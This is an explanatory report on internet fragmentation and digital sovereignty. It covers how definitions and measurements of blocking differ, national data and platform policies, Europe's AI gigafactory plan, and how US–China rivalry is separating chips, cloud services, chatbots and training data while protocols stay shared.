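A government that bans an app usually works through companies. India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, after a deadly border clash with China. Apple and Google removed them from their Indian app stores, and internet providers blocked their servers. A 2024 American law threatened to fine app stores and hosting firms for carrying TikTok if its Chinese owner, ByteDance, did not sell the American business, but it did not require internet providers to block the app. On 18 January 2025 TikTok shut itself off to American users for about 14 hours, and it returned after President-elect Donald Trump promised a delay. A year later ByteDance handed the American app to a joint venture in which it keeps a stake of less than 20 per cent.

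### How the definitions sort the cases

| Case | Drake and colleagues | Milton Mueller | Internet Governance Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Firewall | Governmental, with technical effects | Alignment | User experience, and arguably technical because of the forged names |
| Russian blocking and white lists | Governmental, with technical effects | Alignment | User experience; technical if the national name system gives different answers |
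| Iranian shutdown | Governmental and technical while it lasts | Alignment, and briefly an island | User experience |
| News site that blocks Europeans | Commercial, in response to a law | Not fragmentation | User experience, harmful if forced on readers |
| Paywall | Commercial on a literal reading | Not fragmentation | A difference between users, but not a breach of equal access |
| National ban on TikTok | Governmental | Alignment | User experience |

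The sources directly support only some of these entries. Mueller describes the American attempt to ban TikTok and WeChat in 2020 as a leap towards alignment, and Digital Watch's *PN Internet fragmentation* confirms that the forum's framework puts shutdowns under user experience. The other entries follow from the wording of the definitions.

The 2016 definition is broad enough to include paywalls, which are a business practice that limits access to information, though the paper doesn't list them among its examples. The forum's equality principle handles paywalls better, because the publisher never meant to give the article to everyone. But the forum's framework groups an Iranian blackout, in which packets no longer cross the border, with a search page in another language, even though a shutdown is the closest most people will come to experiencing a broken internet.

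Mueller's definition has the opposite fault, because it doesn't distinguish a country that bans one app from one that blocks most foreign news. It does correctly imply that China could remove the Great Firewall without rebuilding the network, since China still uses the same protocol as everyone else. *The Chinese Firewall*, from the Internet Society, which campaigns for an open internet, overstates China's isolation by describing its system as a national intranet, although most foreign sites still load there.

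It is more useful to ask in each case whether packets can still get through and who decided to block those that cannot. Iran's government blocks nearly all of them, China's blocks selected ones, and a paywall blocks none. On this view, fragmentation is a matter of degree, as Drake (2017) also argues, and can change within hours.

### How to measure it

Researchers measure filtering by trying to reach websites and recording what happens. In July 2024, Wu and colleagues sent requests for 10,000 of the world's most popular domains across China's border, and the national firewall blocked about 479 of them, or nearly 5 per cent. A much larger test by Hoang and Feamster found that roughly one domain in 1,000 was blocked. Its rate was lower partly because it included huge numbers of obscure sites. Neither figure measures the importance of the blocked sites, which include Google, YouTube and *The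 New York Times*.

The results also depend on where the test starts. The same 10,000 requests produced only 411 blocks in most tests from the United States, because the firewall blocks some names only when the request comes from inside China. A researcher working from abroad would have missed 68 sites, about one in seven of those blocked, and all of Henan's provincial firewall. Renting servers inside China solves part of this problem, but it doesn't cover home connections, and testing those could expose volunteers to punishment.

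Reachability tests also leave out people who get around the blocks. ChinaFile's *Leaked Documents Show the Success of China’s VPN Crackdown* (2026) reports that VPNs have become harder for ordinary Chinese users to get, and that outsiders find it harder to estimate how many people still use them. Two countries with identical block lists could differ greatly in what their people can reach online if half the population of one had a VPN.

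The usual count of internet shutdowns comes from the campaign group Access Now, which recorded 296 in 54 countries in 2024, up from 283 in 39 countries the year before. This count gives equal weight to a town that loses its connection during a school exam and a country that loses it for weeks. Monitors also have to decide whether an outage was deliberate. When people in Moscow and St Petersburg lost mobile and home connections on the morning of 23 November 2026, Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026) could not identify the cause. Researchers who watch only route announcements would have missed much of Iran's shutdown in June 2025.

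Traffic figures come closer to measuring the harm. Mobile data use fell sharply across Russia in the first half of 2026, and by 40 per cent in some regions, according to CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026), which attributes the fall to constant blocking. But mobile traffic also falls when people switch to home connections, and operators do not always publish their figures.

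Data localisation laws, which require companies to store or process data inside a country, are harder still to count. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that opposes such laws, counted 67 measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 100 in 40 countries in early 2023. Its figure is lower because the two organisations count different things, not because the number of laws fell, so a trend is meaningful only within one series. Both count a rule about keeping copies of tax records the same as a ban on sending any personal data abroad. Neither count measures whether officials enforce the rules, or how many companies keep data at home without an order.

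No comparable index exists for the technical layer. Digital Watch's *Main Session* reports that speakers at the forum's 2024 meeting asked for measurable indicators. The best available evidence is that the system still works. Digital Watch's *Tackling internet fragmentation* (2024) reports that more than 70,000 networks remain technically unified.

### What is growing and what remains rare

Governmental fragmentation is growing on almost every measure. Access Now's count of internet shutdowns rose only 5 per cent in 2024, but the number of countries with shutdowns rose by more than a third. Data localisation measures more than doubled in four years, by one think tank's count. Russia has gone from patchy blocking to central control in about seven years, and China keeps tightening its already strict system. Since September 2026, Chinese universities, hospitals and government offices have warned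 staff and students against bypassing the firewall, and some have bought equipment that links such activity to named individuals, according to China Digital Times' *【立此存照】“使用即违法* (2026).

White lists may be the most important new development, because censors who use them don't need to know what people might want to read. Censors who ban sites one by one are always behind, since new sites appear every day. Under a white list, a site is blocked until it wins approval. Russia uses white lists only on mobile connections and only during shutdowns, and the limit that Shadayev described is a reason to doubt that they could soon replace the ordinary internet.

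App bans are also spreading, but governments can reverse them easily. Nepal blocked 26 platforms in September 2025, including Facebook and YouTube, and restored them within days after deadly protests. Commercial barriers such as paywalls and geo-blocks are common too, but it is hard to say whether they are growing because nobody counts them the way campaigners count shutdowns.

Splits in the internet's technical foundations remain rare. No large country has adopted a protocol that is incompatible with IP. Some engineers feared that Huawei's "New IP" would become one, but it was never adopted, and Mueller dismisses it as vaporware. No great power has set up a rival DNS root that gives different answers for most of the world's domain names, though Russia has built a system that could do so. North Korea is the only country that permanently keeps almost all of its people off the global internet.

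Governments that filter the internet most likely stay connected to it because leaving would do more economic damage. A government that filters foreign news loses little trade, but one that leaves the common system loses access to customers, suppliers and software. It also can't count on others to join it, and a separate internet is worth less the fewer people use it. Governments would have less reason to stay if the world's two largest digital economies had already stopped doing much business with each other. In 2020 Mueller, who had argued three years earlier that the internet was not breaking up, warned that the conflict between those two countries could in the long run produce a "truly fragmented" system.

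## Digital sovereignty and whether it splits the internet

Governments that keep data within their borders or ban foreign apps often justify these policies as digital sovereignty, a state's control over the data, networks and technology its society depends on. AI sovereignty applies the same claim to the AI stack. Opponents argue that such policies are splitting the internet. The dispute is hard to settle because "sovereignty" has several meanings, some of which have little to do with filters or bans.

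### Four meanings

People use the word for at least four things:

- Legal authority. A state's laws and courts govern what happens on its territory.
- Freedom from coercion. No foreign government can put pressure on the state by cutting off a service or spying on its users.
- Self-sufficiency. The country makes what it needs.
- Individual control. People decide who may collect and use data about them.

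If a hospital in Lyon keeps its records on Amazon's servers near Paris, French law applies to the servers. But the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls anywhere in the world, and the American government could also forbid Amazon from serving the hospital. France also depends on other countries for the chips and much of the software. Moving the records to a French company's servers would reduce American leverage, but it wouldn't give patients any more say over who reads them.

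The meanings of digital sovereignty can also conflict. In May 2020, Apple and Google released software for COVID-19 contact-tracing apps that was designed to prevent health authorities from building a central database of infections (Roberts, 2024). Britain and Germany accepted this design, which protected people's privacy but limited what their governments could do. France refused and built its own app. Roberts argues that sovereignty should mean legitimate control, which requires the consent of the people affected, and that big technology companies have a lot of control but little such consent. A government that takes control from a company may also lack its citizens' consent.

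Official speeches often blur these differences. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, cites a study which found that EU debates have generally put legal independence and competitiveness ahead of citizens' own control.

### How five powers combine them

Internet Policy Review's *The internet is breaking up* sums up four national approaches: "China builds inward, Russia fortifies, India non-aligns, the United States securitises." It calls a fifth, Europe's reliance on regulation, the most sophisticated any democracy has found. The contrast is useful but oversimplified, because the five borrow from one another.

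China puts legal authority and self-sufficiency first. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical systems such as banks and power grids to store personal and other important data in China, and to pass a security review before sending it abroad. In 2024 the government exempted many routine transfers, such as the details a traveller needs to book a foreign hotel. A separate 2021 law gives people rights over the data that companies hold, but does little to limit the state's access. The government has also ordered state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips to make the country more self-sufficient.

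Russia wants the same authority but has less technology of its own. Since 2015 it has required companies to keep Russians' personal data in databases inside the country, and in 2016 its regulator blocked LinkedIn for not complying. Since September 2025 it has also required new phones sold in Russia to come with Max, a messaging app from the Russian company VK that the government promotes as a replacement for WhatsApp.

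India tries to avoid dependence on any one foreign power without making everything itself. Since 2018, its central bank has required payment companies to store Indian payment data only in India. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which is taking effect in stages, is looser and lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government restricts transfers to the destination country. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes India's approach to AI as based on using the technology widely. The government supports models such as Sarvam, trained on Indian languages for schools and health services, and relies on foreign chips and capital.

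American officials have less need to talk about sovereignty, since American companies own most of the platforms. The CLOUD Act extends American legal authority abroad. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 protects Americans from foreign governments by stopping companies from selling large amounts of their sensitive data, such as health records and location histories, to buyers in China, Russia and several other countries. However, it gives Americans no general right to see or delete the data that American brokers hold. The legal scholar Mailyn Fidler, whose work Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises, argues that states increasingly use fragmentation to project power abroad as well as to protect themselves at home. The CLOUD Act also projects power abroad, though it does not itself divide any network.

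The EU pursues all four kinds of sovereignty. Its data protection law, the GDPR, gives individuals rights against any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever the company is based. In June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, added a Technological Sovereignty Package. According to Ibrahim's *Sustaining the Commons in an Age of Digital Sovereignty*, the package includes proposed laws on chips and on cloud and AI capacity, and a strategy for open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change.

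### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's most expensive AI project is a plan for seven "gigafactories", large data centres for training and running AI models. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the Commission wants to use €10 billion of public money to attract another €20 billion from private investors. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum sizes as 75,000 AI chips at four sites and 100,000 at the other three. The minimum total of 600,000 is only slightly more than the about 550,000 chips that Woodward and Rogoyski say the American company SpaceXAI already has in its Colossus 2 data centre.

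Little of the public money is firm. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), governments will promise to buy computing time once the sites are running, rather than pay for construction. The EU has committed €1 billion so far, which member states must at least match, and another €4 billion depends on the EU budget for the years after 2027. The public total reaches €10 billion only if that budget passes and member states match the full €5 billion.

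Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that there had been no bids for the AI gigafactories. That alone proves little, since the deadline was then three weeks away and bidders often wait until the end. But EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), from the EU's supercomputing body, extended one part of the tender to 4 February 2027 because member states had not finished committing their money. Bids for the other part were due on 3 December 2026.

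The gigafactories would put more computing power under European law without making Europe self-sufficient. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware. Open Future adds that large American cloud companies may become major customers, and that under the tender, the services they run there can be exempt from the sites' sovereignty conditions. Europe could then be paying to expand the companies it wants to depend on less.

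### Why no one else can supply the whole AI stack

The EU is a good test of AI sovereignty because it is rich and already has one chokepoint, ASML's lithography machines. It still depends on foreign suppliers in every layer:

| Layer | What the EU has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals and machines | ASML | Most of the refined rare earths it needs |
| Chips | Makers of older and specialised chips | Nearly all AI chips |
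| Data centres and energy | 19 AI data centres | Many components, and electricity as cheap as in the US or China |
| Cloud | Smaller local providers | Any of its own five largest providers, which are all American |
| Models | Mistral | A model at the frontier |
| Applications | Many software companies | Independence from foreign models and app stores |

The figures on data centres and cloud companies come from McNeil. On chips, *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, a presentation by the Commission official Ceccarelli (2026), puts the EU's dependence on foreign AI technology at about 100 per cent.

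Money could fill some of these gaps, but the cost keeps rising. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that continued, the money that pays for one such run today would cover about a fortieth of one in three years. A newcomer would also have to reproduce industries that neither the United States nor China has fully reproduced.

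The compute needed to match older models, however, falls quickly. The paper cites another estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching a three-year-old model takes less than a twentieth of the original compute. A middle-sized country can therefore build a useful model, though not a leading one.

Most states are left with managed dependency, which Woodward and Rogoyski call "managed interdependence". A state buys from abroad, but decides which functions it must be able to keep running if a supplier leaves, and prepares substitutes for those. Their version costs far less than a frontier programme. Domestically controlled machines running open-weight models for government and essential services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language costs less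 than $10 million, and a team to test models and train staff costs tens of millions a year.

Managed dependency replaces services that a foreign government can switch off at once with equipment and model files that it cannot easily take back. For example, a tax office that relied on an American model over the internet would have stopped work within hours when Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026. With an open-weight model ready on its own computers, the office could have continued with somewhat worse results. It would still depend on foreign chips, but a chip embargo works much more slowly because installed chips keep running.

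A country that owns its computing equipment also needs people who can operate it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which consists of ownership, jurisdiction and access rights, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing and change it. Tran writes that a public service leaving a cloud provider may have to rewrite its software, move huge amounts of data, replace its login and monitoring systems, and retrain its staff. A government that has never rehearsed such a move may have full legal authority over a service and still be unable to leave its supplier.

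How much foreign dependence to accept is partly an economic question, which *Sovereign AI* (2025) models as a planning problem with developing countries such as India in mind. Openness to foreign technology brings benefits such as scale and talent, but each unit of openness also does some harm, p, by leaving the country more exposed. If each further unit brings a smaller benefit than the last, a country should open up until the benefit of one more unit falls to p. The order to Anthropic gave foreign governments a reason to raise their estimate of p, and so to become less open, even though Washington reversed the order within three weeks.

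Managed dependency has limits. Much of cyber defence, such as sorting logs and reviewing code, does not need a frontier model, but attackers may have a better model than the defenders. Open-weight models are also a less secure fallback than they seem. The best ones are Chinese, Beijing could stop their release, and in July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep their own copies of the weights rather than count on downloading them later.

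### The argument from sovereignty to fragmentation

Critics of digital sovereignty usually reason in four steps, which Robbins (2026) sets out and disputes in *A Trade-off worth making*, a paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*:

1. States pursue digital sovereignty by certain methods, such as data localisation and rules for foreign platforms.
2. These methods fragment the internet.
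3. Fragmentation is bad.
4. States should therefore not pursue digital sovereignty.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. If only certain methods fragment the internet, a state could pursue sovereignty by other methods. CircleID's *Why digital sovereignty cannot escape its own contradictions* avoids this problem by making a much stronger claim, that the pursuit of sovereignty "invariably accelerates digital fragmentation", however good the intentions.

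Satellite navigation gives reason to doubt that digital sovereignty must split the internet. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo to avoid depending on GPS, China built BeiDou, and Russia revived GLONASS. Ordinary phones now combine signals from several of these systems, which makes their positioning more reliable. Each power became more independent without separating its users from anyone else's, although navigation is an easy case because the satellites only broadcast.

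Whether data localisation or platform rules fragment the internet depends on the definition. They do under the broad definition that Drake and his co-authors proposed, but not under Milton Mueller's narrow one, because every network still uses the same protocol. Robbins accepts that Europeans may lose some services, but describes fragmentation as a choice companies make when they would rather leave than comply. This fits Meta, which warned that European rules might force it to withdraw Facebook and Instagram and then stayed. It fits a small company less well, since complying may cost more than its European customers are worth, and it doesn't fit cases where a government orders a site blocked.

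Robbins mainly disputes the premise that fragmentation is bad, which he says critics tend to take for granted and which assumes that the present internet is good for people. He points to the advertising business that pays for much of it, and to the data brokers who collect and sell personal information. American regulators found that one broker had more than 3,000 categories of data on nearly every American consumer, and another paid $150 million after selling data that helped fraudsters target the elderly. Most of the profits go to a few companies, mainly American ones, while people everywhere bear the harm. Robbins would prefer strong global rules, but until they exist, he thinks states should accept some fragmentation to protect their citizens.

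This shows that an undivided internet has drawbacks, but not that fragmentation removes them. A European social network could track its users just as closely as an American one. The protection comes from the rule against tracking, and the loss of some foreign services is a side effect. Robbins largely agrees, since he says states should not seek fragmentation for its own sake. His argument mainly challenges the unstated assumption that the harm of fragmentation always outweighs what sovereignty achieves. That assumption is hard to defend for every possible law, but it may hold for particular ones. Robbins himself mentions a report that confusion over the GDPR may have stalled 40 cancer studies.

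He also replies to three common charges against sovereignty policies:

- They hold back innovation. Robbins compares them to clean-air laws, which discourage inventions that pollute and encourage ones that do not. ProtonMail, an email service that charges its users instead of showing them advertisements, is his example of what stricter rules might encourage.
- They are protectionist. Robbins answers that European and foreign companies must follow the same privacy rules, whereas a tariff applies only to foreigners. This works for the GDPR but not for policies that favour local suppliers because they are local.
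- They help authoritarian governments. Robbins replies that such governments also abuse courts and police forces, and nobody concludes that states should have neither.

The comparison with the police is the weakest of these replies. A national network that keeps banks and hospitals running without a connection to the outside world makes it much easier for a government to cut everyone else off. ICTworks cites Iran's network against defenders of digital sovereignty, because the authorities relied on it during the blackout of January 2026. A democracy that built the same system would leave it to every later government. The GDPR gives governments no such power, so the charge of authoritarianism has force against some sovereignty policies but almost none against others.

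### Methods that divide and methods that do not

Ibrahim, who works for RIPE NCC, the regional address registry for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, suggests judging a policy by whether it gives people more real choice while networks remain able to work together. By that standard the common methods range from harmless to severe:

| Method | Effect |
|---|---|
| Funding open-source software | Nothing becomes unreachable, and foreigners can use the software too. |
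| Buying cloud services from local companies | The government changes its supplier, and the networks stay connected. |
| Building local exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other directly | Local traffic takes shorter routes, and foreign routes stay open. |
| Data protection rules for all companies | Networks stay connected, but some foreign services may leave. |
| Data localisation | Some data may no longer leave the country, and small foreign companies may leave. |
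| Banning foreign apps | People lose those services. |
| A national name system with its own answers | The same address can lead to different places in different countries. |
| Closing the gateways | Packets no longer cross the border. |

The first three can strengthen the internet, because a country with several suppliers and routes is less likely to lose its connection when one fails. But much depends on how governments carry them out. A local exchange point adds a route if networks are free to use it, but creates a chokepoint if the state forces all traffic through it. Buying from local cloud companies can shift a country's dependence from Amazon to a single domestic company that the government favours. Open-source software becomes a weakness if nobody funds its maintenance.

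*Infrastructural power* (2025) lists other ways for a state to deal with a foreign point of control. A state can build a route around it, break it up, share its management among more countries, or hijack it. Most of these methods leave the network whole, and the paper criticises talk of fragmentation as "paralysing" because such talk can discourage governments from trying any of them.

The greatest danger comes from using the internet's shared registries as weapons. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to withdraw the ".ru" ending from the global list of names and asked RIPE NCC to take back Russian networks' addresses. Both refused, saying they had to remain neutral. If they had agreed, Russia would have had to rely on its own name system at once, and every other government with powerful enemies would have had good reason to build one.

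## How AI rivalry separates technology layer by layer

ICANN and RIPE NCC kept Russia's names and addresses on the shared internet in 2022 because they serve every country. The companies and governments that control the AI stack have no duty to do the same, and the United States and China have begun to exclude each other from parts of it. Some analysts expect this to produce two technological spheres, groups of countries that share hardware, software, services and rules among themselves but exchange few of them with the other group.

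For technology to split into two complete spheres, software written for American chips would have to fail on Chinese ones, or the law would have to forbid people to run it there. Cloud services, models, data and standards would have to be separated in the same way. Separation at each layer can be judged by whether products from the two sides work together and whether customers are allowed to combine them.

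By this test, chips, cloud services and chatbots are separating, more because of legal restrictions than technical incompatibility. Open-weight models, programming tools and the protocols for AI agents still move between the two sides. The rivalry has barely affected the protocols of the internet itself.

### Chips and the software written for them

An AI chip needs programs called kernels, which divide the arithmetic among thousands of small processors and move numbers in and out of memory at the right time. Developers write kernels for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a free software platform that works only on those chips. *Stack battles* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, explains that CUDA is hard to displace because the more developers use it, the more ready-made code they produce, which attracts further developers. Nvidia accounts for about half of the world's installed AI chips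 and as much as two-thirds of their computing capacity.

Huawei's Ascend chips use a platform called CANN, which can't run kernels written for Nvidia's CUDA. A data centre that switches from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's must therefore replace its kernels too.

Most developers, however, never write a kernel. They use PyTorch, an open-source toolkit in which a single line of code can multiply two large tables of numbers. On an Nvidia chip, PyTorch calls a CUDA kernel to do this. On an Ascend chip, a Huawei adapter called torch_npu calls a CANN kernel instead, so in principle the same program runs on both. Huawei helps govern PyTorch, alongside Nvidia, Google and Meta. According to ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, Huawei is also investing in ONNX, an open format that lets a model trained on one maker's chips run on another's.

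Switching to Huawei's Ascend chips is hard in practice. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes setting up two demanding jobs on a machine with 16 of them. In one, a DeepSeek model graded other models' answers, and in the other, a version that could read images took a knowledge test. Huawei's software needed twelve corrections before both jobs worked. One fault corrupted the model's output without an error message, and others shut the service down under sustained load. Yu also had to turn off several features meant to speed up the system. In the end, the image model did at least as well on the test as the reference version.

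This evidence comes from one machine and two unusual jobs, with no controlled comparison against Nvidia. But Yu used V4, a model family that DeepSeek had designed with Huawei's chips in mind, and V4's newest features caused much of the trouble.

Training a model on Ascend chips is harder than running one. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* cites reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. A group that includes Huawei has since used at least 1,000 Ascend chips to post-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro, that is, to tune the behaviour of a model already trained on a huge body of text. The group did not publish how long this took or how efficiently the chips ran. Pre-training, the earlier and much larger stage, is a harder test, although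 Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese developers have begun to train some models on domestic chips.

Chinese buyers are switching from Nvidia to Huawei. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive says its share was about 95 per cent before the export controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

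The same article cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share would shrink to around 8 per cent in 2026. That looks too low by IDC's count, because Nvidia's share for the whole year would be 17 per cent even if it sold nothing in the second half and the market stayed the same size. Bernstein may have measured revenue or computing power rather than the number of chips.

While the hardware separates, the software may become more alike. Zuhair's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR AI Chip Just Won Over Chinese Customers* attributes interest in Huawei's newest chip mainly to CUDA-like programming. AI could also write the missing kernels. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and Su, 2026) explains that new models need more kernels than people can write by hand, and offers a test for AI-written ones. If AI gets good at this, switching chips will take much less effort and CUDA will protect Nvidia less.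 Export controls would then divide the two countries' chips more than any technical difference would.

### Data centres, clouds and cables

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the American licensing rule of November 2026 for data centres with large Chinese customers. Operators must find out who ultimately owns each customer. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social networks, so a Chinese retailer can still rent American chips for that purpose. Countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Many data-centre owners in Southeast Asia may have to choose between American chips and their largest Chinese customers.

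China refuses foreign cloud companies the licences they would need to operate alone, so Chinese partners run Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud regions in mainland China. These regions use much the same software as the companies' other data centres, but customers need separate accounts.

American officials have also worked to limit China's role in undersea cables. HMN Tech, a Chinese company that Huawei used to control, was close to winning the contract for SeaMeWe-6, a cable from Singapore to France. American officials lobbied the telephone companies behind the project and warned them of possible sanctions on HMN. The American company SubCom won the contract in 2022, and two Chinese state telephone companies left the group. The two then planned a rival cable along a similar route, with HMN as the builder. Google and Facebook had already given up a planned link between Los Angeles and Hong Kong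 after American security officials objected. In August 2025 the American telecoms regulator adopted rules under which it refuses, by default, new cable applicants under Chinese control.

These exclusions determine who earns money from a cable and who might tap or cut it. They don't divide the network, because routers will send a packet from Shanghai over whichever route is open, whether SubCom or HMN built the cable. They do lead to duplication, with two cables where one might have been enough. A second cable can make the network more reliable if it takes a different route, though these two would pass through some of the same narrow seas.

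### Chatbots that stop at the border

AI services are the layer where both governments and companies keep the other side out. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China. In July 2024 it began blocking Chinese developers who used its models in their own products, although Microsoft said at the time that its Chinese business customers could still use the models through its cloud. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any company more than half owned by companies from China or other unsupported countries, wherever it operates. The Week describes such blocks as an attempt to keep hostile states from exploiting the models. The Chinese government also blocks ChatGPT, so OpenAI could not open the service to the Chinese public just by changing its own policy.

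Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks of its success in January 2025, but their measures varied widely in strictness. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea suspended new downloads in February and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms. Taiwan, Australia and several American states banned the app only from government devices.

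Most of these measures apply to DeepSeek's own service, which sends what users type to servers in China. A company can avoid this by downloading the model's weights and running them on its own computers. Microsoft and Amazon both added DeepSeek's R1 model to their clouds in the same weeks that governments were restricting the app. The model may therefore still be in use in a country that has banned the service.

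### What models may say

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that could undermine the state. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 services had done so.

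A 2024 technical standard describes how developers test a model before they register it. They keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions, put at least 1,000 of them to the model and need acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The 5 per cent limit keeps developers from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject, including harmless questions about Chinese history or politics.

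The rules don't cover services that are unavailable to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company can offer a less restricted version abroad. But restrictions learned in training can remain in a model's weights. R1 often avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 even when people ran it outside China. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer them. Open weights let people abroad remove restrictions they dislike, which they can't do with a closed model.

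The United States has no comparable registration system. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, but it did not limit what companies could sell to anyone else. American companies still decide what their models refuse to discuss. In Europe, according to The Week, strict rules on copyright and data have led Western companies to delay or withhold some AI tools. A German and an American may have access to different AI tools even though their governments are allies.

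### Web data behind closed doors

AI developers collect much of their training data with crawlers, programs that copy web pages. A site can list the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore the file. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. It found that robots.txt restrictions put more than a quarter of the most important and best-maintained sources fully off limits between the spring of 2023 and the spring of 2024. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers. Cloudflare filters requests on its own network before they reach the site, so the block does not depend on crawlers obeying robots.txt.

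Site owners have a commercial reason to do this. Search engines used to send them visitors in return for copying their pages, but an AI summary often gives readers what they need without a visit to the site. *The Splinternet Has Arrived* (Hiebert, 2026) cites Pew Research Center findings that only about 1 per cent of users click on the links in Google's AI summaries.

This closing of the web has little to do with the rivalry between the United States and China. A newspaper that blocks crawlers usually blocks OpenAI's along with DeepSeek's, and human readers can still open the page. Blocking could add to the separation indirectly, because publishers then sell access, and American publishers have mostly sold it to American companies. China's web was already hard to copy from outside, since much of its public writing is inside apps such as WeChat. If developers on each side train more on data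 the other side can't get, their models may come to contain different information.

### Standards for networks and agents

A shared standard can disappear if enough countries adopt another one. The best-known recent attempt to replace one was New IP, which Huawei and its Chinese partners presented in 2019 to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency in which governments vote. They argued that the existing Internet Protocol would not suit uses such as remote surgery because it does not guarantee that packets arrive, or arrive on time. New IP would have allowed guaranteed delivery times, addresses of different lengths, and gateways between different kinds of networks.

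Critics objected to both the design and the venue. Some feared the design would make it easier for states to track users or cut them off. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that maintains the existing protocols, replied that engineers could extend those protocols to meet the same needs, and that a separate system would create networks that could not exchange data with one another. The ITU did not adopt the proposal. Even if it had, supporters would still have had to persuade network operators around the world to use the new protocol, since approval by a UN agency does not make a protocol mandatory.

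AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, have raised the question of standards again. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, gives agents a standard way to use other software. To book a meeting, for example, an agent requests a list of functions from the calendar's server, such as "find a free hour", and then sends a request in a fixed format. Any agent that follows the protocol can use any calendar that also follows it. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP within months, as did Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. In December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that also oversees PyTorch.

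MCP spread with little government involvement because it was free, useful and arrived before any serious competitor. Chinese developers have proposed their own agent protocols, including the Agent Network Protocol, but they too have published the designs for anyone to use. A split is more likely over the rules for agents that spend money or prove whom they represent, because governments already regulate payments and identity differently. Even then, all these protocols run on top of the internet's existing ones rather than replacing them.

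The internet's shared foundations have therefore held. The type of chip in a data centre does not affect how its packets are routed. According to Hiebert, Milton Mueller considers the domain name system and the regional address registries an exception to the breakdown of global institutions, and says they have "remained truly global".

### Chinese models in Western products

The strongest evidence against separate spheres is how widely Western companies use Chinese open-weight models. Hiebert reports that by late 2025 these models had overtaken American ones in worldwide popularity. That year, Airbnb's chief executive said the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he praised as fast and cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee found that many American companies use Chinese models without knowing it, which suggests that public examples understate how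 common this use is.

DeepSeek built its V4 model around Huawei's chips, but the release did not separate Chinese AI from American hardware, because DeepSeek could not keep the model off Nvidia's chips once the weights were public. Reuters reported that DeepSeek gave Huawei several weeks to prepare for the release and did not offer Nvidia the same chance. On release day, Huawei announced that its whole line of large Ascend systems could run V4, according to the South China Morning Post. Nvidia also offered V4 for download in a ready-made package that day and hosted it on its own website. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running models, handled V4 well on Nvidia's chips from the start.

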